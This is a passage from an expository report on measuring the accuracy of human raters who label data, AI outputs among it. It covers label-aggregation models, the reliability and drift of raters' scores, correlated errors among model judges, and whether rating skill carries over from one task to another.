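Easiness is always positive, and difficulty is its inverse. A rater with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of being right on an item with an easiness of 1, and a 62% chance on one with an easiness of 0.25. As items get harder, every rater's chance moves towards 50%, whereas in the Rasch model it falls towards zero. GLAD alternates between the same steps as Dawid and Skene's method, except that the second step estimates abilities and difficulties instead of error matrices.

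A simulation by Whitehill and colleagues shows why difficulty matters. Fifty artificial raters labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every rater was right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good raters were right 95% of the time and bad raters 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. A bad rater is right on 77% of the images overall, so a method that ignores difficulty gives that rater's vote substantial weight even on hard images, where it carries almost no information.

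The gain was smaller on real data. Twenty online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs involved the muscles around the eyes, and two certified experts supplied the gold labels. GLAD's labels matched the experts' on 78% of the photographs and majority voting's on 72%, a difference of ten photographs. Giving every photograph the more common label would have matched on 64%. Whitehill and colleagues also added artificial raters who tended to give the opposite of the true label. GLAD estimated negative abilities for these raters and so reversed their votes, while majority voting became much less accurate.

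The most direct test of whether abilities can be estimated without a key comes from Wullschleger and colleagues. They used six datasets in which crowds of between 20 and 2,571 people had labelled material that also had gold labels:

- photographs of animals that are easily mistaken for one another
- music clips, by genre
- film reviews, as positive or negative
- pairs of sentences, by whether the first implies the second
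- two sets of labels for small photographs of everyday objects and animals, which appear under the names CIFAR10H and CIFAR10N

The researchers fitted each model twice, once with the gold labels and once without, and correlated the two sets of estimates. Ability estimates matched well on every dataset except CIFAR10N, which has only three labels per image and raters who differ little in accuracy (a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points). CIFAR10H's raters are just as similar, but it has about 51 labels per image, so CIFAR10N's shortage of labels probably explains much of its poor match. Estimates of item difficulty matched less well than those of ability, and estimates of discrimination and guessing matched worse still.

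Better estimates of raters' skill did not lead to much better labels. Wullschleger and colleagues measured the labels by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses members of a category or includes false ones. Item response models had the highest F1 on four of the six datasets, by small margins. On the look-alike animals, the best of them scored 0.846, Dawid and Skene's method 0.843 and majority voting 0.812. On CIFAR10H, every method scored above 0.99, because the majority of 51 people almost always correctly identifies what is in a photograph, such as a truck. An employer who only wants good labels may therefore gain little from the more elaborate models, but they are more useful for finding out which raters are accurate, provided that each item has enough labels.

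None of the six crowds judged AI outputs, and every task had a fairly definite right answer. It remains unclear how well the method would recover abilities from preference labels, where tastes differ.

### Agreement with other raters as a sign of accuracy

There is also a much simpler method, which needs no iteration. Suppose a rater and a colleague make independent yes-or-no judgements, and are right with probabilities *p* and *q*. As with a rater and a faulty answer key, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

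chance of agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

If the colleague is right 70% of the time, a rater who is right 90% of the time will agree with the colleague on 66% of items, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree on 54%. In general, the difference between two raters' rates of agreement with the colleague equals the difference in their accuracy times (2*q* − 1), where *q* is the colleague's accuracy. The more accurate rater therefore agrees more often whenever *q* is above one half. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the order reverses, and the 90% rater agrees on 42% of items while the 60% rater agrees on 48%.

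In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) averaged each person's agreement with everyone else, because an employer may not know whether a particular colleague is more accurate than chance. They proved that the more accurate of any two people will have the higher expected agreement, as long as the rest of the group is right more than half the time on average and people's errors are independent.

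They tested this on four sets of judgements with known outcomes. The table gives the rank correlation between people's accuracy and their average agreement with others, where 1 would mean that both put people in the same order.

| Judgement | People | Cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, from mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Skin cancer, from images of lesions | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
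| World events, in the Good Judgment Project | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 members of the public | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Kurvers and colleagues also selected people by how much they agreed with their peers on some cases, then measured their accuracy on others. Those who had agreed most were more accurate than average on the new cases, and 20 to 30 decisions were enough to identify them. Inaccurate people made different mistakes, so they agreed less with everyone than accurate people did with one another.

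The weaker result for mammograms may have to do with how rare cancer was. Only 27 of the 155 women had it, so a radiologist who leaned towards "no cancer" would often agree with colleagues. But the researchers' measure of accuracy gave the women with cancer, as a group, as much weight as those without.

This method would suit an employer with many raters, yes-or-no questions of fact, and no budget for gold labels. It is less clear that it would work for preference labels, because the raters who agree most with others may just have the most common taste.

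### Shared mistakes and mistaken majorities

All these methods that work without gold labels become unreliable when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose two contractors pass every item to the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, while a third works honestly and is right 90% of the time. The first two always agree, so they form the majority, and the honest rater matches them on 74% of items. Dawid and Skene's procedure, started from the majority vote, will estimate the first two raters' accuracy at 100% and the honest rater's at 74%.

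Knowing the raters' true accuracies would not be enough to get the right labels. Each cheat's vote would have a weight of 1.39, so the two together would outweigh the honest rater's 2.20, even though they are one opinion counted twice. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three AI raters, two of which share training data and prompt templates. In this case, a calculation that assumes the raters are independent gets the wrong label even when it uses their correct accuracies.

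Shared mistakes are a particular danger with model judges, which often have training data and model families in common (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026). In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges were all wrong on 51 items of one dataset, and no weighting of the judges can recover a correct answer that none of them gave. Some of those gold labels were doubtful, since on 22 of the items no answer had the support of half the human raters. Dawid and Skene's method, which weights judges by their estimated errors, hardly helped. Compared with majority voting, it was slightly more accurate on one of four datasets, slightly less accurate on two and equal on the other.

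Even without copying each other, most raters can make the same mistake. Imagine 100 answers, of which 20 contain a subtle error that nearly everyone misses. On the other 80, the majority is right. A specialist labels 76 of those 80 correctly and catches all 20 subtle errors, so is right about 96 answers but agrees with the majority on only 76. An ordinary rater who does equally well on the 80 but misses all the subtle errors is right about 76 and agrees with the majority on 96. Ranking raters by agreement would place the ordinary rater above the specialist. Kurvers and colleagues found in their data that agreement was associated with accuracy only on cases where the majority was right.

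GLAD and Dawid and Skene's method can favor a correct minority, as they did for Ana, but only if that minority appears reliable on other items. If the specialist's record on the ordinary answers is no better than anyone else's, the labels give no evidence that the specialist is right in the 20 disagreements. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that some of these models fit the data equally well if one reverses every label and the sign of every ability and difficulty. Fit alone therefore cannot distinguish a good group of raters from a bad one. They avoid the reversed solution by starting from the majority vote, which works unless more than half the labels are wrong.

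A few gold labels help here. Whitehill and colleagues' method lets an employer fix the labels of items whose answers are known, and it then adjusts its estimates for all the other items accordingly. The most useful known items would be ones that tend to mislead people, such as fluent answers with a planted mistake, because the majority vote is already a fair answer key for ordinary items.

Gold labels cannot solve the problem when there is no single right answer. Wullschleger and colleagues warn that ability estimates may be biased against raters with valid views that most others do not share. If 70% of raters find a joke harmless and 30% find it offensive, a model that assumes one true label will count the 30% as mistaken, lower their estimated ability, and give their votes less weight on other jokes.

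### What an estimated ability means

The models estimate a rater's "ability" relative to the items and other raters in one dataset, without assuming that it carries over to other jobs. Each dataset has its own zero point, so a rater with an estimated ability of 1 on chatbot comparisons and 0.5 on medical summaries has not necessarily done worse on the summaries. Like a raw score, the estimate also mixes skill with effort and shared taste.

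Putting both tasks into a single Rasch model would not show that the skill is general either. The model's formula includes only one ability per rater, so someone who is excellent at chatbot comparisons and poor at medical summaries would appear middling at both. To find out whether Ana's advantage carries over, an employer has to estimate her ability on each task separately and see whether she ranks high among the same colleagues on both.

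## Whether differences between raters are real and last over time

An employer can compare raters' ranks on two tasks only if their ranks on each task reflect more than luck.

### Subtracting luck

Suppose 40 raters each label 50 gold items. Their average score is 80%, and the standard deviation of their scores is 8 points. If all 40 were equally good, luck alone would still spread their scores by

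√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or 5.7 points.

The observed variance (the standard deviation squared) is the sum of the variance from luck and the variance from real differences. It is 64, and luck accounts for about 32 of it, so real differences account for the other 32. Reliability is the share that comes from real differences, which is 32/64, or about 0.5.

A rater's true accuracy is the share of labels they would get right over a very large number of similar items. The best estimate of it lies between the rater's score and the group's average:

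estimate = average + reliability × (score − average)

A rater who scored 92% probably has a true accuracy near 86%. About half of this rater's lead over the average is likely to be luck, because people with top scores tend to be both good and lucky. On 50 new items, the same rater will most likely score about 86%, a change known as regression to the mean, and the employer may wrongly conclude that the rater has stopped trying. Raters who scored 68% will average about 74% the next time, so any warning or training they receive in between will appear to have worked.

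As each rater labels more items, luck evens out but real differences remain. If the true spread stays the same and each rater labels 200 items, luck contributes 8 of a total variance of 40. Reliability rises to 0.8, and the estimated true accuracy of a rater who scored 92% rises to about 90%.

| Gold items per rater | Spread from luck alone | Reliability | Best estimate for a rater who scored 90% |
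|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 0.17 | 82% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 0.50 | 85% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 0.80 | 88% |
| 450 | 1.9 points | 0.90 | 89% |

A short entrance test can identify people who are guessing, but it does little to show who is best among the rest. Even a perfect score on a ten-item test would suggest that one of these raters has a true accuracy of only about 83%. With 50 items and a pass mark of 85%, about 11 of the 40 would pass, and about five of those would have a true accuracy below 85%. With 200 items, about nine would pass, including about three with a true accuracy below 85%. These counts assume that true accuracies follow a bell curve. Instead of a very long entrance test, an employer could set a lenient one and then mix gold items into the ordinary work to add to each rater's record.

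Reliability also depends on how much the raters taking the test differ from one another. If the true differences between raters were twice as large, 50 items would give a reliability of 0.8. If an employer hires only high scorers, the hired raters differ less, so the same test ranks them less reliably.

### Split-half and test-retest reliability

Employers can also estimate reliability directly from the scores. For split-half reliability, they score the odd-numbered and even-numbered items separately and correlate the two sets of scores. In the example with 50 items, the halves would correlate at about 0.33. Each half is shorter and therefore noisier than the whole test, so a standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, converts the correlation *r* into the reliability of the full test:

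reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*) = 0.67 / 1.33 = 0.5

To measure test-retest reliability, the employer tests the same raters again on another day. A rater with a migraine will do badly on both halves of one session, so the migraine is counted as a real difference between raters in split-half reliability, but not in a retest a month later. If the split-half figure were 0.5 but scores a month apart correlated at 0.3, 50% of the variation in scores would be luck, 30% would be lasting differences between raters, and 20% would be real but temporary differences.

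Retesting raters on new items with gold labels shows whether their accuracy lasts, while retesting them on the same items shows only whether they are consistent. Raters may remember their earlier labels, and a rater who believes something false will make the same mistake twice. Someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, whether or not that answer is better. But if an item has one right answer and a rater labels it differently on two occasions, at least one of the labels is wrong, so an inconsistent rater cannot be highly accurate.

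### Crowd workers over months

The main long-run evidence on accuracy comes from Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016). *A Glimpse Far into the Future* followed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as they helped build a large collection of labelled images. Over nine months, workers wrote more than five million descriptions of parts of images. In three-month projects, workers also wrote about 830,000 question-answer pairs about images and cast about 2.5 million votes on whether such pairs were relevant and correct. Only the voting resembles rating AI outputs.

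The gold labels came from majority votes by the workers themselves. The researchers checked 1,000 of these labels by hand and agreed with 98.2% of them.

The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more. The average change ignores direction, so rises and falls do not cancel out. The last column follows from the standard deviations that Hata and colleagues published for the workers' accuracies and changes, but does not appear in their study.

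| Work | Workers | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end | Average change per worker | Implied correlation, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% | 3.3 points | 0.86 |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 3.1 points | 0.74 |
| Voting on questions and answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% | 3.1 points | 0.30 |

The workers as a group hardly changed. Voters also became about 25% faster without becoming less accurate, so there was no sign of general fatigue.

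But the study gives weaker evidence that the best voters stayed the best. The standard deviation in accuracy between voters was only about 4 points, so changes of 3 points were enough to reorder many of them. A correlation of 0.30 means the most accurate voters at the start were only somewhat more likely than others to be the most accurate at the end. The correlation might be higher in a more varied group, since these workers needed a 95% approval rate on earlier jobs.

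Some people's accuracy stayed steady while their effort fell. About 7% of the people describing images, and 2% of those writing questions, began repeating phrases that would suit almost any picture. Their accuracy scores did not show this change because their work was still correct.

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to test whether workers do only the minimum required. They had 1,134 people judge whether short phrases correctly described parts of images. Each set of 58 phrases included three attention checks with gold labels, and a worker's rating was the share of their last 30 checks that they answered correctly. Some workers risked having their work rejected if their rating fell below 96%, and others only if it fell below 70%. In each group, only some workers could see their rating and the threshold.

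If workers had been holding back effort, the stricter threshold should have raised their accuracy. Average ratings were between 93.3% and 95.2% in all four groups, and the differences could have been due to chance. But of the 267 workers who could see a threshold of 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below it, so the strict threshold affected who stayed more than how well they worked. This is some evidence against effort as the main source of differences, but the checks were so easy that extra effort could hardly have improved scores on them. One asked whether "a very tall sailboat" described a woman in a white dress.

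Struggling workers may have left before they reached 100 tasks, which could also explain the steady accuracy in the long-run data.

In the study's best-known result, the researchers took people who had completed at least 200 question-writing tasks and used their average accuracy on the first five tasks, about 70 question-and-answer pairs, to predict their accuracy in the last tenth of their work. The average error was 3.4 percentage points. Guessing the overall average of 87.8% for everyone already came within 6.9 points on average, so using early work halved the error, which is good evidence of lasting differences between writers.

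Using far more early work barely improved this prediction. An average over the first 200 tasks was still off by 3.0 points, more than luck would explain with so many items. A curve that allowed for learning during the first few tasks reduced the error to 1.4 points, so an employer might give new raters some practice before scoring them. Hata and colleagues made these predictions only for writing, and the low correlation for voting suggests that a few early tasks would predict a rater's later accuracy less well than a writer's.

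### Lapses and drift

Averages over months can hide short periods of poor work. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined the CIFAR10H crowd, in which 2,571 workers each labelled 200 small photographs whose correct labels were known. They compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 photographs and the second 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 workers (0.7%).

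Luck could explain a few of these drops, but not the worst ones. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got much worse. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch in the middle and then fully recovered, yet this worker passed nine of the ten attention checks. Half of the 18 workers passed enough checks to meet the dataset's standard, so an employer relying on those checks would have kept them.

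These workers had only 200 easy items to label, and fatigue may matter more in longer or harder work. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning and 72% in the late morning.

It is harder to tell what has drifted without gold labels. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, as people do when they stop thinking about each item.

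But agreement depended on timing. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The gaps were much longer in the later batches, which overlapped with coursework deadlines and exam preparation. Abdulmumin and colleagues had the students work independently, but three people seldom reach the same tweet within a minute unless they are working side by side. Some of the early agreement may have come from conferring. If so, the students' own judgement may have declined less than kappa did. The study measured agreement, so it cannot establish whether any of the students became less accurate.

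### Asking the same rater twice

Few researchers have had raters judge the same AI outputs twice, and their groups were very small. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, where one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten of them returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

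If we ignore ties and assume that each choice was an independent attempt to report a settled preference, 68% agreement would mean that each attempt succeeded about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. These people would then score only 80% on average, even against an answer key that perfectly recorded their settled preferences. So two raters may disagree partly because neither would give the same answer every time. The 68% comes from only 75 comparisons, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 79%.

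The retest could measure only consistency, not accuracy, because these people were the only authorities on which answer they preferred. Some may have changed their minds between the tests.

Other kinds of judgement seem to be more repeatable, though the evidence is thin. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar pairs of AI answers were. Each saw three pairs again in reverse order, and the paper reports high stability. But the repeats could come as soon as a dozen items after the originals, so people may have remembered the pairs.

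In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two raters labelled sentences from research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label as before 61 times and the other 67 times. One of them called 5.6% of sentences from recent papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on another day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this rater's threshold apparently changed between sessions. An employer who compared this rater's labels from the first day with a colleague's from the second could mistake that change for a difference between the two people.

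Ghafouri and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies out of 100. They found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same reply to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. One rater scored the same ordinary reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater probably had no real opinion to report. Because they selected these cases for inconsistency, the cases don't show how common the problem is.

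One recommendation is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. This would help identify raters who answer at random, but luck also affects consistency scores. A rater who is consistent 68% of the time in the long run will score below 58% or above 78% on about a third of 20-item checks.

### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The raters came from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI, rather than the AI's answers, on a scale from 0 to 100.

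PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly:

1. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy.
2. For each rater and theme, they calculated how much the rater's scores varied within the theme.
3. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the theme made no difference to how much the scores varied.
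4. They split the raters at the median ratio, repeatedly drew groups of five from each half and from the full pool, and took majority votes.

Compared with the full pool, the verdict changed for 17 requests when all five raters came from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came from the less consistent half. Using a random half of the raters would also have changed some close verdicts, but the researchers do not report how many. The 18.6% therefore combines the effects of inconsistency and of using different people.

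The ratio is also an imperfect sign of unreliability. A careful rater who gives low scores to mild requests about self-harm and high scores to dangerous ones may appear inconsistent, because their scores vary widely within that theme.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that amount. An employer who filters raters for consistency would therefore also be choosing stricter ones. PluriHarms has no gold labels, so nobody can tell from these data whether the stricter scores were more accurate.

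The most useful result on lasting skill may be that inconsistency, as measured by this ratio, varied much more by theme than by rater. In the researchers' statistical model, traits such as age and politics predicted very little of the variation in the ratio. Of the variation that remained after allowing for those traits, differences between themes accounted for about 51% and differences between raters for about 11%.

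### Temporary influences that raters share

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' labels in the same direction. They propose that raters under sustained strain may come to prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation.

If raters make a fifth of all labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points (0.2 × 15). Hiring more raters in the same conditions does not remove this shift. Raters who share conditions also provide less independent information. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and labels within a group correlate at only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

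These numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no data from raters, so they measured neither accuracy nor consistency. They say their idea would be supported if several raters' labels drifted at once within sessions as distressing prompts accumulated. Labels that stayed stable after researchers allowed for changes in topic, model and guidelines would weaken it.

An experiment showed that another temporary influence, reading a description of a model beforehand, can affect ratings. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, randomly assigned 162 people to use one of six AI models after reading a description that made it sound better than it was, worse than it was, or neither. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence 5.5 out of 7, and those who had read the unflattering one rated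 it 4.8. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description did not affect the quality of what people produced with the model, as scored by GPT-5.

Participants in Morabito and colleagues' experiment gave their impressions of a whole model. Raters usually judge single answers, often without knowing which model wrote them, so the effect on ordinary labels may be smaller. Still, if half of a company's raters had read an enthusiastic announcement about its new model and knew they were rating that model, they could appear more lenient than their colleagues for a few weeks.

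Comparing raters with one another will not reveal an influence that shifts them all equally, because their ranks and agreement may stay the same. An employer can check for such an influence by giving raters comparable gold items in different weeks. If everyone's scores fall together, either the raters have changed or the newer items are harder. Repeating some of the old items helps to distinguish the two.

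## Whether accuracy in one task predicts accuracy in another

Suppose the employer has tested its raters often enough to know that Ana is consistently better than Ben at comparing chatbot answers. To learn whether she would also be better at checking medical summaries, it needs scores from the same raters on that task. It can then correlate the two sets of scores, provided both tasks have sound gold labels.

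### Correcting a correlation for noise

Luck in either test pulls the correlation towards zero. Even if exactly the same skill decided true accuracy on both tasks, two short tests would put the raters in somewhat different orders. A standard correction estimates how closely the abilities themselves are related:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

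If the scores correlate at 0.30 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √0.30, or 0.55. Squaring this gives the share of variation common to the two abilities, about 30%. The skill would be partly general, but most of what makes someone good at one task would not help with the other.

An employer choosing raters sees only their noisy scores, so it will gain less than one would expect from the figure of 0.55. In the earlier example of 40 raters, a rater who scored 92% was 12 points above average, and about 6 of those points were probably luck. If true accuracy varies as much on medical summaries as on chatbot comparisons, we should expect this rater to be only about 3 points above average on the summaries.

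Small groups also give very uncertain correlations. With 40 raters, an observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0 and 0.56. After correction, that range widens to about 0 to 1. With 250 raters, the corrected range narrows to roughly 0.33 to 0.75. Raters should do the two tasks on different days, so that one bad day cannot lower both scores.

### One factor or several

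With three or more tasks, researchers can use factor analysis to look for a small number of unobserved abilities, called factors, that would explain all the correlations between tasks. A task's loading is its correlation with a factor. If the tasks share only one factor, the correlation between any two tasks equals the product of their loadings.

The table shows two imaginary sets of results from four rating tasks.

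| Pair of tasks | If raters differ in one shared ability | If they differ in two separate abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Finding factual errors and finding faulty reasoning | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Comparing chatbot answers and spotting unsafe plans | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 0.27 | 0.10 |

The average correlation is 0.27 in both columns. A single factor on which every task has a loading of 0.52 reproduces the first column exactly. No single factor fits the second column. There, someone who finds factual errors will probably also find faulty reasoning, but may be no better than others at comparing chatbot answers. An employer who looked only at the average would use one entrance test in both cases, which would be a mistake in the second.

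Tasks can also correlate because they have the same format. If all four tasks use the same screen and the same seven-point scale, raters who handle that scale well may score higher on all of them. *Is domain-general object recognition ability a novel construct?* (Smithson and Gauthier, 2026) describes how vision researchers dealt with this problem when studying object recognition. Object recognition here means telling apart similar members of one category, such as two birds or two keys.

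Researchers often compared people's memory for faces with their memory for one other category, usually cars. The correlation between the two was about 0.37, and some researchers took this to mean that recognising faces was a separate skill. Later studies with more categories found correlations ranging from 0.02 for cars and leaves to 0.56 for butterflies and leaves. A researcher who tested only one of these pairs could have concluded that the skill was entirely specific or largely general, depending on the pair.

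In 2019, Richler and colleagues ran a much better study. They invented five categories of objects, so that nobody could have an advantage from earlier experience, and used each category in three differently designed tasks, making 15 tests in all. From the three tests for each category, the researchers estimated people's ability with that category, leaving out noise and anything peculiar to a single test. One general factor explained 89% of the variation in these five abilities. People had practised with four of the categories and had never seen the fifth, but this made no difference to the result.

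The 89% figure describes abilities after noise is removed, and raw scores are much less closely related. In earlier work with familiar objects, the average correlation between accuracy on one category and accuracy on another was 0.33. A skill can therefore be almost entirely general even though a short test of it in one category poorly predicts scores in another.

A similar study of raters would combine several subjects with several kinds of label. For example, raters could judge answers about cooking, medicine and law, and for each subject compare pairs, give scores from one to seven and look for planted mistakes. Different people would have to write the nine answer keys. Otherwise, raters who shared the key writer's taste could score well on every task and seem to have a general skill.

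### How careless raters can look like a general skill

Even this design would give a misleading result if some raters were not trying. Suppose 36 of 40 raters work carefully. They average 80% on each of two tasks, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and their scores on the two tasks are uncorrelated. The remaining four click at random and score about 50% on both. Across all 40 raters, scores on the two tasks will correlate at about 0.56.

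Without the four careless raters, the correlation between tasks would be zero. Correcting for noise makes their effect larger, raising the correlation to about 0.74. Adding more tasks does not help either, because every pair of tasks would correlate at about 0.56, and factor analysis would find one strong general factor. That factor would only separate people who read the answers from people who did not.

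Attention checks can remove people who click at random, but not those who read quickly and miss details in every task. An employer could find out how much of a general factor comes from such differences in effort by paying a randomly chosen half of the raters a bonus for accuracy. If the correlations between tasks were much weaker in that half, differences in effort probably explain much of the correlation among the other raters.

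Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing Your Annotator*, report a result that depends heavily on this kind of difference between groups. They examined whether two one-minute tests could predict how reliably someone would label emotion in videos. People turned a mouse wheel to track the brightness of a green screen in one test and the pitch of a sound in the other. Both tests had an exact right answer. The same people then watched 30 one-minute clips of shooting games and used the wheel to show how engaged the player seemed to be.

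The 20 raters were ten trained researchers and students, and the ten best of 25 crowd workers. Barthet and colleagues called a rater reliable if the rater's line tended to rise and fall with the correct line. The game clips had no correct line, so they compared each rater's line with the median of the other raters in the same group. The short tests correctly predicted whether a rater would be reliable on the clips for 16 of the 20.

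All ten crowd workers failed both the short tests and the clips, so they account for ten of the 16 correct predictions. Among the ten trained raters, the tests correctly predicted performance on the clips for only six, little better than chance. The crowd workers were also unlikely to pass on the clips, because each had to match the median of four other crowd workers who had failed the short tests. Even a careful worker could therefore have appeared unreliable.

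Working conditions may also affect how well accuracy in one task predicts accuracy in another. Among trained raters, who all used the same equipment in the same room, the correlation between accuracy in tracking brightness and in tracking pitch was 0.89. Among the ten crowd workers, who used their own equipment, it was −0.29, which could easily be chance in a group that small. Someone with poor speakers would do badly on pitch but not on brightness, so differences in equipment can hide an ability that the two tasks share.

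### The missing study of AI text

No published study appears to have correlated the same people's scores across several kinds of text judgement, such as finding factual errors, checking reasoning, comparing pairs of answers and spotting unsafe advice. There is therefore no direct estimate of how far Ana's skill at judging chatbot answers would carry over to medical summaries.

Cost may be one obstacle to testing whether accuracy in one task predicts accuracy in another. Testing 250 raters on 100 items from each of four tasks, at two minutes an item, would take more than 3,300 hours of paid work, and somebody would first have to write 400 sound gold labels. Preference pairs are particularly hard to label because the right choice in many of them is a matter of taste. A researcher could use only pairs with a planted mistake in one answer, but the results would be weak evidence of accuracy on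 other preference pairs.

Companies that supply raters may already have scores from the same people on several projects, so a rough version of the study could be cheap. But they usually let only successful candidates go on to the next project. Suppose scores on two tasks correlate at 0.30 among all applicants. If only the top half on the first task go on to the second, the correlation among them will be about 0.19. A company that ignored this would underestimate how general the skill is. To avoid this, it could admit a random sample of lower scorers to the second task, or correct for the narrower range of scores. Laeber's claim that Prolific's successful candidates can handle any task would need evidence of this kind.

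Until someone collects direct evidence, the closest evidence comes from judgements of images, ordinary crowd work and psychologists' studies of how well people judge one another.

### Telling AI-made faces from real ones

In *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces*, Chow, McGugin and Gauthier (2025) asked whether some people are consistently better at a task that hardly anyone had practised. Their AI Face Test shows 75 pairs of faces, each pair for 1.5 seconds. Each pair contains a photograph of a real person and a face made by StyleGAN, an early image generator. Participants pick the real face and are not told whether they were right.

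The researchers recruited American adults online until 250 had passed every attention check, which reduces the risk that careless answers produced the results. A week later, 100 of these people retook the same test. Their two scores correlated at 0.70, or 0.88 after correction for noise. People may have repeated some mistakes because the pairs were the same, but luck alone clearly doesn't explain their differences in accuracy on these pairs.

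To find out where the differences came from, Chow and colleagues also gave people two tests of object recognition and two of face recognition. The object tests used invented shapes. In one, people memorised six shapes and later picked them out from similar ones. In the other, they saw a shape briefly and then tried to find it among three shapes.

Scores on the AI Face Test correlated at 0.22 with object recognition and at 0.20 with face recognition. The correlation with object recognition is low partly because the two object tests were short. They correlated with each other at only 0.29, which implies that their combined score has a reliability of about 0.45 as a measure of general object recognition ability. The AI Face Test had a reliability of 0.80. Correcting for the unreliability of both measures raises the correlation to 0.22 / √(0.45 × 0.80), or about 0.37.

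Chow and colleagues used more elaborate statistical models that remove noise in a similar way. The first treats face recognition and object recognition as separate but correlated abilities. In that model, people one standard deviation better at object recognition were expected to be 0.49 standard deviations better at picking the real face (the standardised coefficient), and the model explained 23% of the variation in that ability. The second treats object recognition as a broader ability that also contributes to recognising faces. In this model, the coefficient for object recognition was 0.37, and the model explained 14% of the variation.

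Face recognition ability did not improve prediction in either model. People who were good at recognising faces did somewhat better, but apparently because they were good at recognising objects in general. Vanderbilt University's *New study examines why some people can more easily detect AI imagery* therefore slightly overstates the result when it lists face recognition among the things that did not predict success.

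People with more experience of AI were not more accurate. The researchers asked people how often they used AI, whether they made images with it, and how well they could describe the signs of an AI-made picture. The answers had a correlation of −0.03 with accuracy.

The second study, with another 250 people and the best 60 pairs, compared object recognition with general intelligence. The intelligence tests covered vocabulary, grammatical reasoning and imagining where the holes would be after a folded sheet of paper was punched and unfolded. Intelligence correlated with accuracy at 0.08, and the analysis favoured no relation. Object recognition again correlated with accuracy at about 0.20. In the statistical model, it had a coefficient of 0.43 and explained 18.5% of the variation in accuracy. Chow and colleagues had to change their planned model because scores on the paper-folding test depended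 on object recognition as well as intelligence.

Choosing raters by their object recognition would give an employer only a modest gain in accuracy. Across the two studies, the top 10% of people in object recognition picked the real face 67% of the time, compared with 56% for the bottom 10%. Most of the lasting variation in accuracy is still unexplained.

Chow and colleagues found some evidence of how object recognition ability helps. They had ChatGPT-4o, an AI model, score the faces for visible clues such as skin texture, lighting and hair. Object recognition ability mattered most on pairs in which the real face had few obvious signs of being real. People with weaker object recognition seemed to depend more on clues, including misleading ones. The differences for individual clues were too small to be certain.

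The faces came from an old generator because people would score close to chance on faces from the best modern ones, leaving too little variation to measure. *Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent* (Gauthier, 2026) used newer faces made with ChatGPT-4o and compared them with poor-quality webcam photographs. In two studies, with 68 and 101 people, object recognition again predicted accuracy after allowing for age, gender and intelligence. The conference summary gives no figures for the strength of the relation.

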